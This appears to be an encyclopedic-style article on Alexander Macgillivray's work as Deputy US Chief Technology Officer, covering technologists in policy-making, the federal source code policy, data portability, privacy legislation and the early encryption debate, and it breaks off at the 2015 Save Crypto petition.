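# Alexander Macgillivray as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, 2014–2017: privacy, data, encryption and artificial intelligence

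## The post, the office and the case for technologists in policy-making

Alexander Macgillivray, a lawyer who had been Twitter's general counsel, served as a Deputy US Chief Technology Officer in the Obama White House from September 2014 to January 2017. The US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), a post President Obama created in 2009, is the White House adviser on technology policy. Macgillivray worked under Megan Smith, the third CTO. The job involved several questions that governments still debate: how much control people should have over the data that companies hold about them, whether companies must keep encrypted messages readable to police, and what government should do about artificial intelligence (AI). It also involved an underlying question about process, which was whether people who understand how technology works should help make policy.

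Macgillivray started as a litigator at the Silicon Valley firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, with clients such as the Internet Archive and the copyright group Creative Commons, then spent 2003 to 2009 as a senior lawyer at Google, heavily involved in the legal fight over the company's book-search service. Macgillivray was general counsel at Twitter from 2009 to 2013, and Just Security's contributor biography, *Alexander Macgillivray*, says the job also covered public policy, communications, and trust and safety. The Washington Post's *White House names Google's Megan Smith the next Chief Technology Officer* (2014) described Macgillivray as a "staunch defender of the free flow of information online" who also wrote code, including a script to find unanswered Gmail messages. The White House announced Smith and Macgillivray together on 4 September 2014. Macgillivray succeeded Nicole Wong,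 according to Primack's *Obama makes it official* (2014). Tagg Magazine's *First Lesbian Named as U.S. Chief Technology Officer at White House* (2014) reprinted the announcement. It gave Macgillivray a portfolio of internet policy, intellectual property, and the intersection of big data, technology and privacy, but did not list encryption or AI.

### An office that advised

The CTO's team belonged to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. *Exit Memo* (Holdren and Smith, 2017), the account that OSTP's director and the CTO left for the next administration, defines the team's mission as advising the president and senior staff on how to use technology, data and innovation. The team could bring people together, draft proposals and argue for them, but it could not write regulations or give orders to agencies,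 so it needed an office with authority to act.

In Axios' *Exit Interview with America's Chief Technology Officer*, a joint interview with Macgillivray at the end of the administration, Smith said the difference from industry was that "we weren't shipping product." Axios calls Smith the second CTO, but Aneesh Chopra and Todd Park had both held the post before her. The holder of an advisory job like this largely decides what it involves. Park spent part of his time helping to rescue HealthCare.gov, the government's troubled health-insurance website, and The Washington Post expected Smith to turn the post back towards setting an agenda.

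In May 2015 the team gained another deputy, Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator. Macgillivray and Smith announced the appointment in *The White House Names Dr. Ed Felten* but assigned Felten no portfolio, so the announcement doesn't show how the two deputies split the work. Smith told Axios that Felten and a colleague, Terah Lyons, had led the team's public town halls on AI. This makes Felten the more visible deputy on AI but leaves open who handled most other things.

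### A technologist at every table

The team's central belief was that a policy group should include a technologist for the same reason that it includes a lawyer or an economist, according to the White House web page *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*. The page adds that leaving out any of these disciplines can lead to worse decisions. The team called this technical expertise "TQ", for tech quotient.

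Smith told Axios that she had found plenty of talent in government, but no senior technologist in the room except at places like NASA and the National Institutes of Health. She told Fortune (2016) that the technical staff were "buried" or sitting in some contractor's space, away from their colleagues. On this view, seniority and timing matter as much as knowledge. An engineer whom officials consult after they have settled on an option can only say whether it will work, while one who is there from the start can point out that the choice rests on a mistake about the technology, or that nobody has listed a cheaper option. Smith later told ITPro in *Obama-era CTO* that an hour's consultation between technologists and civil servants is "just oil and water" and that the technologist has to join the team.

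DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist, told FedScoop's *Obama's biggest achievement in tech* that people had begun to look around the room and ask who the technologist was, even in the Oval Office. His account suggests that the habit was catching on, but he had a stake in the answer, and it only covers who attended meetings. Whether technologists improved the decisions is much harder to establish, since nobody can repeat the same meeting without them.

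The team tried to turn the belief into a procedure through the Tech Policy Task Force. Its members came from the White House's technology offices and its other policy councils, the bodies that prepare decisions for the president. According to Holdren and Smith, the task force could start its own policy work, such as the federal source code policy and the White House's AI initiative and report. It could also advise on or help lead an agency's work, as it did with the State Department on extending internet access abroad, and answer technical questions from other councils, including on encryption and cybersecurity.

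The task force had a wide remit but no formal authority. Holdren and Smith urged the next administration to consider including such groups in the processes of core policy-making bodies such as the National Security Council, which suggests that the task force's place there was not yet secure. Such a body could consult it about encryption but presumably didn't have to.

### What Macgillivray claimed, and what counts as evidence

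When Axios asked about accomplishments, Macgillivray first named the task force, saying that "our creation" of it had "really changed how the White House was able to do policy". Macgillivray then cited work on open-source policy and "kickstarting the AI strategy", and finally helping to loosen a firewall policy that had restricted which websites White House staff could open. The last item is minor beside a national AI strategy, but it may be the most telling, because the firewall had kept people who were making internet policy from seeing parts of the internet.

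As the "our" in "our creation" suggests, it is hard to tell what any one deputy did, because White House staff work collectively and most of their work goes out under somebody else's name. The best evidence is what Macgillivray signed or said, such as the Felten announcement or the Axios interview, followed by what others reported Macgillivray doing. The output of the team or the administration is the weakest evidence, because it doesn't show who did the work. Even Macgillivray's own statements have limits as evidence, since people giving exit interviews are describing their own importance.

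Official records could in principle settle more. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public has been able to request Obama White House records since January 2022, five years after the administration ended. However, a president may keep certain categories closed for up to twelve years, which for Obama means until January 2029. One of these categories is confidential advice among the president's advisers, and a deputy CTO's main work was giving advice.

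Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In November 2014, two months after Macgillivray's appointment, Obama publicly urged the Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency, to protect it with strong rules, and the commission adopted such rules in February 2015. Smith went on PBS NewsHour to explain the president's statement. Macgillivray's documented contribution is a comment in a joint interview with Smith. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *US CTO on network neutrality critics*, he said that Obama had held the same position all along and that the press's surprise each time was "a little weird". This is first-grade evidence that Macgillivray defended the position in public, but it doesn't show that he shaped it.

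### Who made the Federal Source Code Policy?

The open-source policy on Macgillivray's list shows how credit can get lost even when work is well documented. Federal agencies were spending more than $6 billion a year on software, through more than 42,000 transactions. When an agency paid a contractor to write new software, it often failed to secure the right to share the code, or had the right but didn't use it, so another agency might pay for much the same program. In August 2016, Scott and Rung (2016) tried to stop this by issuing instructions to every department in *Federal Source Code Policy*.

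Under the policy, an agency that needs software must first look for something the government already has, then for a commercial product, and may commission custom code only if neither will do. If it does commission code, the contract must at least give the whole government the right to reuse and modify it. The agency must then list the code in an inventory and make it available to other agencies, with limited exceptions that its chief information officer must approve and document. The policy does not cover national security systems or code that already existed.

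A second part required each agency, during a three-year pilot, to release at least 20% of its new custom code every year as open source, which anyone may inspect, use and improve. Scott and Rung could point to cases where this had already worked. Federal developers had published the code behind a site showing how people use government websites, and Philadelphia and Boulder had reused it for their own sites.

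Tony Scott was the US chief information officer and Anne Rung the chief acquisition officer, and the policy came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB can instruct agencies on how to buy and manage technology, which the CTO's team could not do. The names on the document therefore reflect who had the authority to issue it and reveal little about who conceived or drafted it. Holdren and Smith list the policy among those that the task force helped to "initiate and create", while Macgillivray claimed only to have worked on it. Scott and Rung trace the policy to a commitment in the administration's open-government plan of September 2014, the month Macgillivray was appointed, so the idea may not have begun with either the task force or its deputy CTO. Macgillivray seems to have helped carry out a promise that the administration was already making, but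 none of these accounts establishes how much he helped.

Some critics said the policy went too far, but more of the serious criticism held that it did too little. Kern (2016), in *White House Releases Federal Source Code Policy To Advance Sharing Across Agencies*, quotes the columnist Bryan Lunduke, who wanted all agency code released under a free software licence and called the small public share "ridiculous and short-sighted". Lunduke also complained that the policy lacked clear rules on licensing, without which outsiders cannot be sure what they may do with the code. Another weakness was that each agency chose which code to release and could measure its 20% by lines of code, number of modules or cost, so it could meet the target with whatever was easiest to release.

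Comments attributed to Homeland Security staff made the opposite complaint. They compared open code to the "Mafia having a copy of all FBI system code" and called for removing the 20% requirement. The department said the comments had gone out by mistake and did not reflect its official position. The comments also misjudged the policy, because agencies chose which code to publish, and Scott and Rung told them not to choose code covered by the exceptions.

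In 2026, an agency that commissions custom code must still let other agencies use it, with some exceptions. Congress made this a legal duty in the SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The Act does not require agencies to release the code to the public. That was the purpose of the pilot, which was due to lapse in August 2019 unless OMB renewed it, so Lunduke's complaint still has some force.

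### Vision, repair and the revolving door

Some people who wanted better technology in government thought the CTO's office was the wrong place to start. One was danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, whose board Macgillivray later joined. *The US Federal Government Needs a VP of Engineering, not a CTO* (boyd, 2020), written as the Biden administration was preparing to take office, drew on fieldwork in and around government. In a mature technology company, boyd explained, the CTO faces outwards and supplies the vision, while the vice-president of engineering faces inwards, finds out why teams cannot deliver, and removes the obstacles. boyd argued that a CTO on top of a broken organisation is a figurehead, and is tempted to build new things in a separate office because fixing the old ones is slow and dull. In boyd's judgement, the Obama team brought in plenty of technologists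 but never invested in the vice-president's role.

boyd's list of repairs contains little that an engineer would recognise as technology. It starts with procurement, where outsourcing had drained agencies of money and institutional memory. Hiring and staff development come next, after decades of neglect. Last is communications, which each new administration hands to campaign staff whose skill is speaking to its own supporters. boyd rejected the idea that government technology fails for want of talent, and feared that Silicon Valley recruits would arrive believing exactly that.

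Smith could answer part of this. She had told Axios that government was full of talent, and she insisted on joining teams to avoid the fly-in expertise that boyd feared. Holdren and Smith could also point to groups that did hands-on work in the agencies: the US Digital Service, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and the General Services Administration's technology unit, which included a software team called 18F. The source code policy was a small repair to procurement, because it changed what agencies had to demand in their contracts. These replies weaken boyd's criticism but do not fully answer it, because sending capable people into agencies does not fix the hiring and contracting rules that hamper the people already there. The criticism applies much more, though, to how government builds software than to Macgillivray's portfolio, which included policy questions, such as encryption, that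 even a superb vice-president of engineering would not have resolved for the president.

The other objection, which bore directly on Macgillivray's portfolio, was that the advisers came from the companies their advice would affect. When the White House announced the appointments, Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, told The Washington Post of concerns about "the continuing role of Google officials working at the White House". Chester wanted Smith to say publicly, before she started, whether she supported the way Google targeted advertising at individuals. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, admired Macgillivray for Twitter's resistance to censorship but worried about a "revolving door between Silicon Valley and government".

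Smith came straight from Google, Macgillivray had worked there for six years, and Wong, the previous deputy, had also worked there. The overlap was closer on copyright, because Macgillivray had been a lawyer on Google's side of the book-search dispute and now had intellectual property in his portfolio.

Defenders of the appointments vouched for the people chosen. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had taught Macgillivray, could not "imagine better appointments", and even the Motion Picture Association of America, which had every reason to be wary of a Google Books lawyer, welcomed them. Defenders also argued that advisers who cannot issue rules cannot do favours for their old employers on their own. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because technologists were brought into policy-making to influence decisions, and their sympathies could affect those decisions as well as their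 expertise. Nor does personal integrity address the structural concern, which is more about shared assumptions than favours. People who have spent a decade at the same few companies may find the same things obvious. The objection would be easier to dismiss if the technologists had also come from universities, regulators and consumer groups. Felten, who came from Princeton and the Federal Trade Commission, was a step in that direction. The team's 2016 inquiry into data portability was a more direct test, because large platforms and their users could want different things.

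### "We aren't going to go backwards"

Shortly before the Trump administration took over, Axios asked Macgillivray whether the work would last. He said he had been slow to see the point of a smartphone but had never gone back to a flip phone, and that government would be the same: "We aren't going to go backwards, and technology is really nonpartisan."

OSTP had grown to its largest size ever under Obama, but John Culberson, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded it, saw no need for a large staff. He said that he would be "hard-pressed to identify any tangible, specific accomplishments", as Ambrose (2017) reported in *Agency 'Exit Memos' Urge Next Administration to Build Upon S&T Policy Initiatives*. The office was badly placed to answer him because its successes appeared under other people's signatures.

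The deputy's post did not stay empty for long. On 2 March 2017 Macgillivray and Wong discussed the future of the CTO's office on a panel hosted by EFF, and the next day news broke that Michael Kratsios, formerly chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, would take the job they had both held. According to ITPro, the posts of CTO and president's science adviser were both still vacant in 2018. Smith preferred to talk about what had continued, chiefly the Digital Service and the Innovation Fellows. Kratsios later became CTO (Fortune, 2025), but boyd wrote at the end of Trump's first term that OSTP had lain dormant for four years.

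The Biden administration was friendly to technologists but also left the senior post empty while a deputy carried on the work, which makes it harder to attribute all this to one president. Macgillivray returned to the White House in December 2021 as principal deputy CTO, and Johnson, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, noted that the office was still looking for a CTO to lead it. Eighteen months later, Biden had nominated nobody. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023) reported that Macgillivray had effectively been running the office when he left that June.

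Events in 2025 undercut the prediction more seriously. In January Trump turned the US Digital Service, Smith's best example of continuity, into the US DOGE Service, the base for a cost-cutting campaign across the agencies. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, one of the teams whose open-source practice Scott and Rung had presented as a model. Macgillivray was right that government would not give up the technology, and the DOGE campaign gave some technologists more power inside agencies than Smith's team ever had. But the smartphone comparison fails because it treats the teams as if they were the device. People keep a phone because they find it useful every day, while an advisory office or a software team in the executive branch lasts only as long as the people in charge want it. The duty to share code is more secure because Congress wrote it into law, and undoing it would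 take another act of Congress.

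## Personal data: privacy law and the right to a copy

Data portability is a person's ability to get a copy of the data that a service holds about them and use it elsewhere. In their September 2016 White House post, *Exploring Data Portability*, Macgillivray and Jay Shambaugh, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, asked the public whether government should do more to make this possible. The post announced a request for information, a formal notice inviting comments before a federal office decides on a policy. No other policy document from these years is more clearly linked to Macgillivray. Ted Wackler, OSTP's deputy chief of staff, signed the notice in the Federal Register (2016), but it listed Macgillivray as the contact and the addressee for letters.

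### Which data, and in what form

Macgillivray and Shambaugh pointed out that companies offering data portability meant different things by it. Some counted only what the user had typed in as the user's data. Others included what the service had observed, such as usage records, or even inferred, such as interests predicted from the websites a person visited. Some companies considered data portable if users could see it on a screen, while others thought a new service had to be able to read it.

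A video-streaming account shows how much depends on the answers:

| Kind of data | Visible on a screen | Usable by another service |
|---|---|---|
| Entered (ratings, watchlist) | The subscriber can look up old ratings | A rival imports the ratings, so the subscriber need not start again |
| Observed (what the subscriber watched, and where they stopped) | The subscriber can scroll through a viewing history | A rival resumes each series at the right episode and learns the subscriber's tastes |
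| Inferred (predicted tastes, likelihood of cancelling) | The subscriber learns that the service expects them to leave | A rival receives the first company's own analysis |

A company could offer only the top left-hand box and truthfully say that it gave users access to their data, but a departing subscriber would have to copy out the ratings by hand. The bottom right-hand box raises the opposite problem, because the company made the predictions and can reasonably claim to own them. Most of the competitive value is probably in the middle row, because a viewing history takes years to build up and neither the subscriber nor a rival can recreate it.

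In May 2016, the European Union published its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018 and gives people a right to the personal data they have provided. Companies must supply the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, preferably by sending it directly to the new service, as Diker Vanberg (2018) explains in *The Right to Data Portability in the GDPR*. European regulators read "provided" to include observed data but not inferences. The top two boxes on the right of the table show the data covered.

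Even the difference between the columns is not clear-cut, because a file that software can read may make no sense to the person who downloads it. For that reason, the National Association for Trusted Exchange (NATE), a non-profit that works on patients' access to their records, asked for both kinds of format in its response to the request.

### What a copy is good for

The administration had been offering people copies of government-held data since 2010 through its My Data programmes. The Department of Veterans Affairs started the first, Blue Button, so that veterans could download their health records. More than 5.4 million veterans had used it by May 2014, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014). Green Button did the same for household energy use, and 48 utilities and electricity suppliers, which together served more than 59 million homes and businesses, had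 committed to offering it. Other tools let people download their tax records and federal student-loan data. All of these programmes began before Macgillivray joined the White House.

Macgillivray and Shambaugh's first reason for going further was that people need backups. People who keep photographs and tax returns with an online service can lose them if it closes or changes its business. Having a copy also makes it easier for customers to switch to a better or cheaper rival, which gives the existing company more reason to improve. Companies might gain too, since people may trust a service more if they know they can leave it. Downloading a copy also lets people see what data the company has kept.

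In its letter to Macgillivray, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2016), a digital-rights group, argued that control over how, when and why other people use one's data was a larger benefit of portability than backups. It gave the example of Revolv, a hub for running locks and sound systems at home. The maker ended support in February 2016, less than three years after the hub went on sale, and the hub stopped working that May. Portability alone would not have solved this problem, because a downloaded file cannot operate a lock. Revolv's customers also needed other companies' equipment to work with their devices.

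Macgillivray and Shambaugh also raised an economic objection, less obvious than the privacy one. A company may spend heavily to attract a customer and expect to earn the money back over several years. If customers can leave easily, it may spend less on them or pursue only those likely to pay off quickly, and some people would get worse offers. This is plausible, but neither the post nor the official notice estimated the size of this effect or of the gains from competition.

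The security objection is that if users can export all their data in one file, so can a thief who has their password. CDT, citing the legal scholars Peter Swire and Yianni Lagos, warned that one case of identity fraud could become a lifetime breach of personal data. It added that people might gather copies from many services in one place, which would make a tempting target. Companies can reduce these risks by checking identities carefully and delaying large exports, but these steps make portability less convenient.

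CDT also noted that much personal data concerns more than one person, a problem that better security would not solve. A user who moves a photograph to another service also moves the images of other people in it, whatever privacy settings those people had chosen. This matters far more for social network data than for bank statements.

The post gives little support to the revolving-door worry that Macgillivray favoured his former employers. It set out the benefits to users before the drawbacks and at greater length, and it included questions about requiring portability as well as encouraging it. This is fairly weak evidence against favouritism, though, because Google, where he had worked, already let people export their data through a tool called Takeout. A portability rule would therefore have required less of Google than of companies that offered no way to export data.

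### Require it or encourage it?

CDT said that it supported data portability rights, but it recommended measures much softer than a law. It asked government to bring companies together, run pilot projects, educate the public and set an example with its own data, while industry developed common formats. CDT feared that a general mandate would burden small companies most, and it doubted that one technical approach could suit every kind of service.

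The Center for Data Innovation reached a similar position from a different starting point. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that is generally wary of regulating technology. The Center valued portability because data becomes more useful when a second service can build on it, and because lower switching costs help competition. In *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Castro and New said that government should in many cases encourage portability rather than mandate it, but that it had a larger role in highly regulated sectors. The Center was later more specific. In *Comments to the FTC on Data Portability*, Omaar and Castro (2020) supported targeted requirements in sectors such as health care, education and financial services, or where there were clear opportunities to benefit consumers.

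So the two groups disagreed less about mandates than about why portability mattered. Both positions share a weakness. Encouragement can persuade a company that gains from portability, such as a new service hoping to import its rivals' customers, but it is much less likely to persuade a dominant company that profits from keeping its users, which is where portability would help competition most. CDT's own letter called locking users in "a sensible business strategy" and observed that companies feared losing customers if they publicised their export tools.

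The legal mandate in health care also fell short. Patients had a right to electronic copies of their records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy. But NATE (2016) reported that many providers were not giving patients the required access, because the providers did not know how, faced charges from their software suppliers or ran into other barriers. Most record systems could produce only part of a patient's file in a single action.

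NATE wanted the government to impose a more specific requirement, that every organisation covered by HIPAA adopt at least one list of trusted apps. Hospitals and doctors could already send records by a kind of encrypted email, but first they had to know that the receiving app was trustworthy. NATE maintained a list of apps that had agreed to common privacy and security rules, together with the digital certificates that proved their identity. A hospital that installed the list could send records to any app on it. NATE had a stake in the proposal, because by its own account it ran the only such list specifically for consumers' apps. Still, its diagnosis, that a right to a copy is worth little unless somebody enforces it and the systems at both ends can exchange records, does not depend on this remedy.

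### Twenty-two responses

Comments closed on 23 November 2016, about two weeks after the presidential election, and OSTP published a summary in January 2017, days before the administration ended. MeriTalk reported that the request drew 22 responses. OSTP's earlier request on big data and privacy had drawn more than 70. With so few responses, all from people and organisations that chose to write in, the request could supply arguments and examples but almost no evidence of what the public wanted.

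Macgillivray wrote in the summary that "access to health data and the ability to share it can save lives", because doctors need it to make the right diagnosis. He said some commenters had linked poor portability to higher costs and unnecessary repeat tests. The summary suggested a review of publicly funded institutions that might be benefiting from data blocking, which means keeping health information from patients or other providers. Some respondents wanted new legislation, while others wanted more power for the health department to enforce existing law, or more field tests of whether record systems met federal standards.

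Outside health care, according to MeriTalk, many respondents thought further regulation was unnecessary and preferred incentives, consumer awareness and open standards. OSTP also heard that some companies used data exported from other services but did not offer the same portability for their own. That complaint is a reason not to rely on goodwill, since these companies evidently understood the value of portability and still withheld it.

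There was too little time left for the summary to lead to a rule, and OSTP had no power to issue one. Macgillivray and Shambaugh had said from the start that they would report the comments "to aid future policy makers". Congress had already prohibited data blocking in health care through the 21st Century Cures Act, which Obama signed in December 2016, though the health department took several more years to produce the detailed rules.

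### A privacy bill with few friends

A right to see one's data had been part of the administration's privacy policy since February 2012, when the White House published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Despite its name, this was a set of principles, not a law. The seven principles were individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. Macgillivray was still at Twitter at the time and was appointed more than two years later.

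On 27 February 2015 the White House released a discussion draft of the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of 2015*, which would have turned the principles into law. It would have applied to most companies that handle personal data. Companies would have had few extra duties if they used data in ways that were reasonable in the context of their dealings with a customer. For other uses, they would have had to analyse the privacy risks and take steps to reduce them, usually by giving people clear notice and a way to limit the use. A streaming service could presumably have used a viewing history to recommend films, but selling that history to an insurer would probably have triggered the extra duties.

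The draft only partly provided for portability. It would have entitled people to "reasonable access to", or an accurate representation of, the personal data a company held about them. Its definition of personal data included data the company had created, so it arguably covered every row of the streaming table, including the inferences. But it did not require a reusable format, so a company could have complied by showing the data on a screen. The draft encouraged machine-readable formats for privacy notices, but not for the data itself.

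The draft let industries write their own codes of conduct. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a code protected people at least as well as the Act, a company that followed it would have had a complete defence against enforcement. This was meant to keep the law flexible as technology changed, but it helped lose the bill the supporters it most needed, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals described in *White House privacy bill taking fire from all sides*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, did not trust industries that had opposed strong privacy measures to write the rules. Two senior House Democrats, Frank Pallone and Jan Schakowsky, objected that the bill would override stronger state laws, cap penalties and spare new companies from fines for their first eighteen months. Jeffrey Chester, who had also questioned Smith's appointment, complained that the bill gave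 the FTC no power to make its own rules. The FTC doubted that the protections were strong and enforceable enough.

Most technology companies were unhappy with the bill too. Their trade group, the Internet Association, said it cast "a needlessly imprecise net", and the head of the Consumer Electronics Association warned that it could hurt innovation. Microsoft welcomed the draft, but few others did. The bill's flexibility was meant to reassure businesses, but they found it vague, and privacy advocates saw it as a loophole. The bill had no obvious route through Congress, because prominent Democrats opposed it and Republicans controlled both houses. The following month, lawyers at the firm Wiley correctly called it "almost certainly a non-starter" in *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue*.

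Neither the draft bill nor the association's report on the reaction to it names Macgillivray, and the 2014 big data report had assigned the drafting to the Department of Commerce. He probably had a view of the bill, since it fell within his portfolio and he had been in the job for five months when the draft appeared.

### Data, prices and discrimination

That 2014 report, which John Podesta, the president's counselor, and four other senior officials signed four months before Macgillivray's appointment, also extended the privacy debate to discrimination. The officials said that analysis of large data sets could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment and other areas, even where nobody intended to discriminate. They urged civil-rights and consumer agencies to hire people with the technical skill to detect such discrimination.

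A second report, in February 2015, covered differential pricing, in which sellers use data to charge people different prices for the same thing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wrote in *White House Report on "Big Data" Explores Price Discrimination, Opaque Decisionmaking* (2015) that the White House had acknowledged the failure of self-regulation. If EPIC read the report correctly, it is somewhat at odds with a bill released the same month, which relied on industry codes, although the FTC would have had to approve those codes.

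The third report, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*, followed in May 2016 and used case studies from lending, employment, higher education and criminal justice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*, the report separated problems with an algorithm's input data from problems with how the algorithm works. If a bank's staff unfairly turned down applicants from certain neighbourhoods for years, a system trained on their decisions may do the same, even if its data don't include race. The bank's records also make it possible to test for this, which is much harder with a loan officer's hunches.

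EPIC stressed the new report's warning that algorithmic systems are "not infallible" and depend on imperfect data and designers. New (2016), who also worked on the Center for Data Innovation's portability comments, argued in *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data* that the 2014 report had rested almost entirely on hypothetical harms and that the new one was far more productive. The two readings are compatible because an algorithmic system can reproduce past bias and also help investigators find it.

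The right to a copy would help only a little with this problem. Someone who can see a company's inferences about them might spot a mistake and challenge it, which is an argument for the broadest reading of "user data". But nobody can tell from one person's file whether a system treats one group worse than another, because that requires comparing many people. Under the 2015 draft bill, if a company used data outside its proper context and this led to adverse decisions about a number of people, the company would have had to test for unequal effects by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and keep the results.

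*White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, credited the 2016 report to Macgillivray's colleagues Smith, Patil and Cecilia Muñoz, who directed the Domestic Policy Council. It did not name Macgillivray. His portfolio included the subject, but that is not enough to show he was an author.

### The handover

The administration's final statement on privacy was *Privacy in our Digital Lives*, a 21-page report with a foreword by Obama dated 17 January 2017, three days before he left office. It listed the administration's achievements and advised future administrations to consider baseline privacy principles for all companies, hire more privacy specialists and treat privacy as a bipartisan issue. It described the 2015 draft bill as a continuing guide for companies and consumers, although the bill had made no progress. The report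 named no staff authors, so it provides no evidence of Macgillivray's involvement. It did not discuss data portability, although OSTP published its summary of the comments the same month.

Many of the gains the report listed applied to one industry or group, such as children, students or broadband customers. Congress and President Trump repealed the broadband privacy rules within a few months. Schneier (2017) noted in *New White House Privacy Report* that the report disappeared from the White House website during the transition. A copy remained in the Obama archive.

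In 2026 the United States still has no general federal privacy statute, and portability depends largely on the industry and the state. In July 2025 the government again relied on voluntary action for health records when CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, announced pledges from companies to make them easier to share. Brookings' *Assessing privacy risks in the White House's private health tracking system* points out that most third-party health apps fall outside HIPAA. A patient who moves a record to one of them may therefore gain a usable copy but lose much of the law's protection.

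## Encryption: whether companies must keep data readable to police

In September 2014, the month Macgillivray joined the White House, Apple released an iPhone operating system under which it could no longer unlock customers' phones, and Google planned the same for Android. The FBI wanted companies to remain able to open phones and messages when a judge ordered it, and the argument lasted for the rest of Obama's presidency. The White House had not listed encryption in Macgillivray's portfolio, but he took part in at least one important meeting about it.

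### Who holds the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long secret number, can read it. A company can obey an order to produce readable data only if it has access to the key. Companies that store files online often keep a key so they can help customers who forget their passwords, and they can use it to answer a warrant. In some strong encryption designs, though, the keys exist only on users' devices. A messaging company that uses such a design handles only scrambled text, so it can tell police who wrote to whom but not what they wrote.

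Exceptional access is a built-in way for the government to read encrypted data when it has legal authority. Critics call it a backdoor. The best-known method is key escrow, in which someone stores spare keys for the police. *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by a group of experts that included Macgillivray, explains that if many of these keys are kept in one place, a single break-in could expose many or even all users. Without the stored keys, an attacker would have to break into phones one at a time.

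Keeping messages in transit readable to police is even harder. Modern systems use a separate key for each message, so that someone who steals one key cannot read the rest. To let police read last month's messages, somebody would have to save or link keys that are designed to be separate and short-lived.

### The FBI's case

Six weeks into Macgillivray's job, FBI director James Comey argued for police access in a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Going Dark* (Comey, 2014). Judges could already authorise searches and wiretaps, so he asked for no new power to do either, but he worried that a judge's order might turn out to be "nothing more than a piece of paper". A 1994 law required phone and broadband companies to build wiretapping into their networks, but it did not cover most newer communication services.

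Comey said the obvious alternatives all had shortcomings. Phone records show who called whom but not what they said. Cloud backups omit some of what is on a phone, and people with something to hide are the most likely to switch them off. Guessing the password won't work if the phone erases its key after too many attempts. Even if a court could order suspects to reveal their passwords, someone facing 30 years in prison for producing child pornography would refuse and accept 30 days in jail for contempt.

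He also described cases in which phone data had been decisive. In Los Angeles, a two-year-old girl had died and there were no witnesses, but her parents' text messages proved that her mother had caused the death and that her father had known what was happening. In Kansas, phone data helped clear several teenagers accused of rape.

These cases are strong evidence that phones matter to justice but much weaker evidence about encryption, because the police got the data in each case. Comey acknowledged this and said investigators were finding more and more devices they could not open, but he gave no figures. The FBI later claimed it had failed to open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted and that the true number was much lower.

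### The case against, from activists and the Pentagon

Comey insisted that he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and that companies could limit the risks by building in this access from the start. Security engineers saw no technical difference between a front door and a back door, because a court order restrains the police but not a thief who has stolen the key.

Civil society groups added that other governments would ask for the same access. EFF asked how a company that had built special access for American police could refuse it to China or Russia. Access Now, another digital-rights group, pointed to gay and transgender people in the Middle East and North Africa who rely on encryption to avoid persecution by their own governments. Comey's safeguards do not answer this objection, because they depend on independent judges, and the same technical capability would work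 in a country without such judges.

Some of the most effective opposition came from inside the government. Defense Secretary Ash Carter told a security conference in March 2016 that encryption was "absolutely essential" to the Pentagon, whose equipment depends on being connected. Defence and intelligence officials feared that foreign powers could use the FBI's techniques to extract data from government phones, according to a New York Times report that the Star-Advertiser printed as *Apple standoff reveals cracks in policy front*. Carter also warned against a law written "in an atmosphere of anger or grief".

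Nobody could accuse Carter of indifference to terrorism, so he was a more awkward opponent for Comey than any activist. But the security agencies also had less to lose from encryption than the police did. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the government's best codebreakers and needs no warrant to spy on foreign adversaries. A detective trying to get into a locked phone has neither advantage.

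Fortune's *Apple Case Exposes Ongoing Government Rift Over Encryption Policy* (2016), a Reuters report citing a dozen people familiar with the debate, put the Justice Department and the FBI on one side and the Commerce Department, the State Department and OSTP on the other. Commerce feared that requiring companies to keep data readable would drive customers to foreign competitors. State had funded encrypted tools for dissidents abroad. Macgillivray worked at OSTP and probably shared its position.

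### No law, but no promise either

In April 2015 the White House still hoped for a technical solution that would satisfy everyone. Michael Daniel, its cybersecurity coordinator, wanted Silicon Valley to devise strong encryption that one party could lawfully break without letting others in, according to a report by Joseph Menn excerpted by Dissent (2015) in *White House seeks Silicon Valley help on strong yet breakable encryption*. No such design appeared. Officials considered several options for a law and rejected them as technically and politically unfeasible, Geller later reported in *White House officials dodge encryption debate in discussing cyber plan*. In October 2015 the administration announced that it was "not seeking legislation at this time".

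The intelligence agencies' top lawyer wrote in an email quoted by The Intercept about "keeping our options open" in case encryption was shown to have hindered the response to an attack. Two of Reuters' sources said Obama also privately asked large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, to work towards a voluntary agreement on exceptional access. Apple said it had never seriously considered a backdoor.

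EFF and Access Now wanted a firmer commitment. On 29 September 2015 they launched the Save Crypto petition on the White House's petition site, asking Obama to reject any law, policy or mandate that would undermine security. It passed 100,000 signatures within a month, enough to oblige the White House to respond within 60 days.

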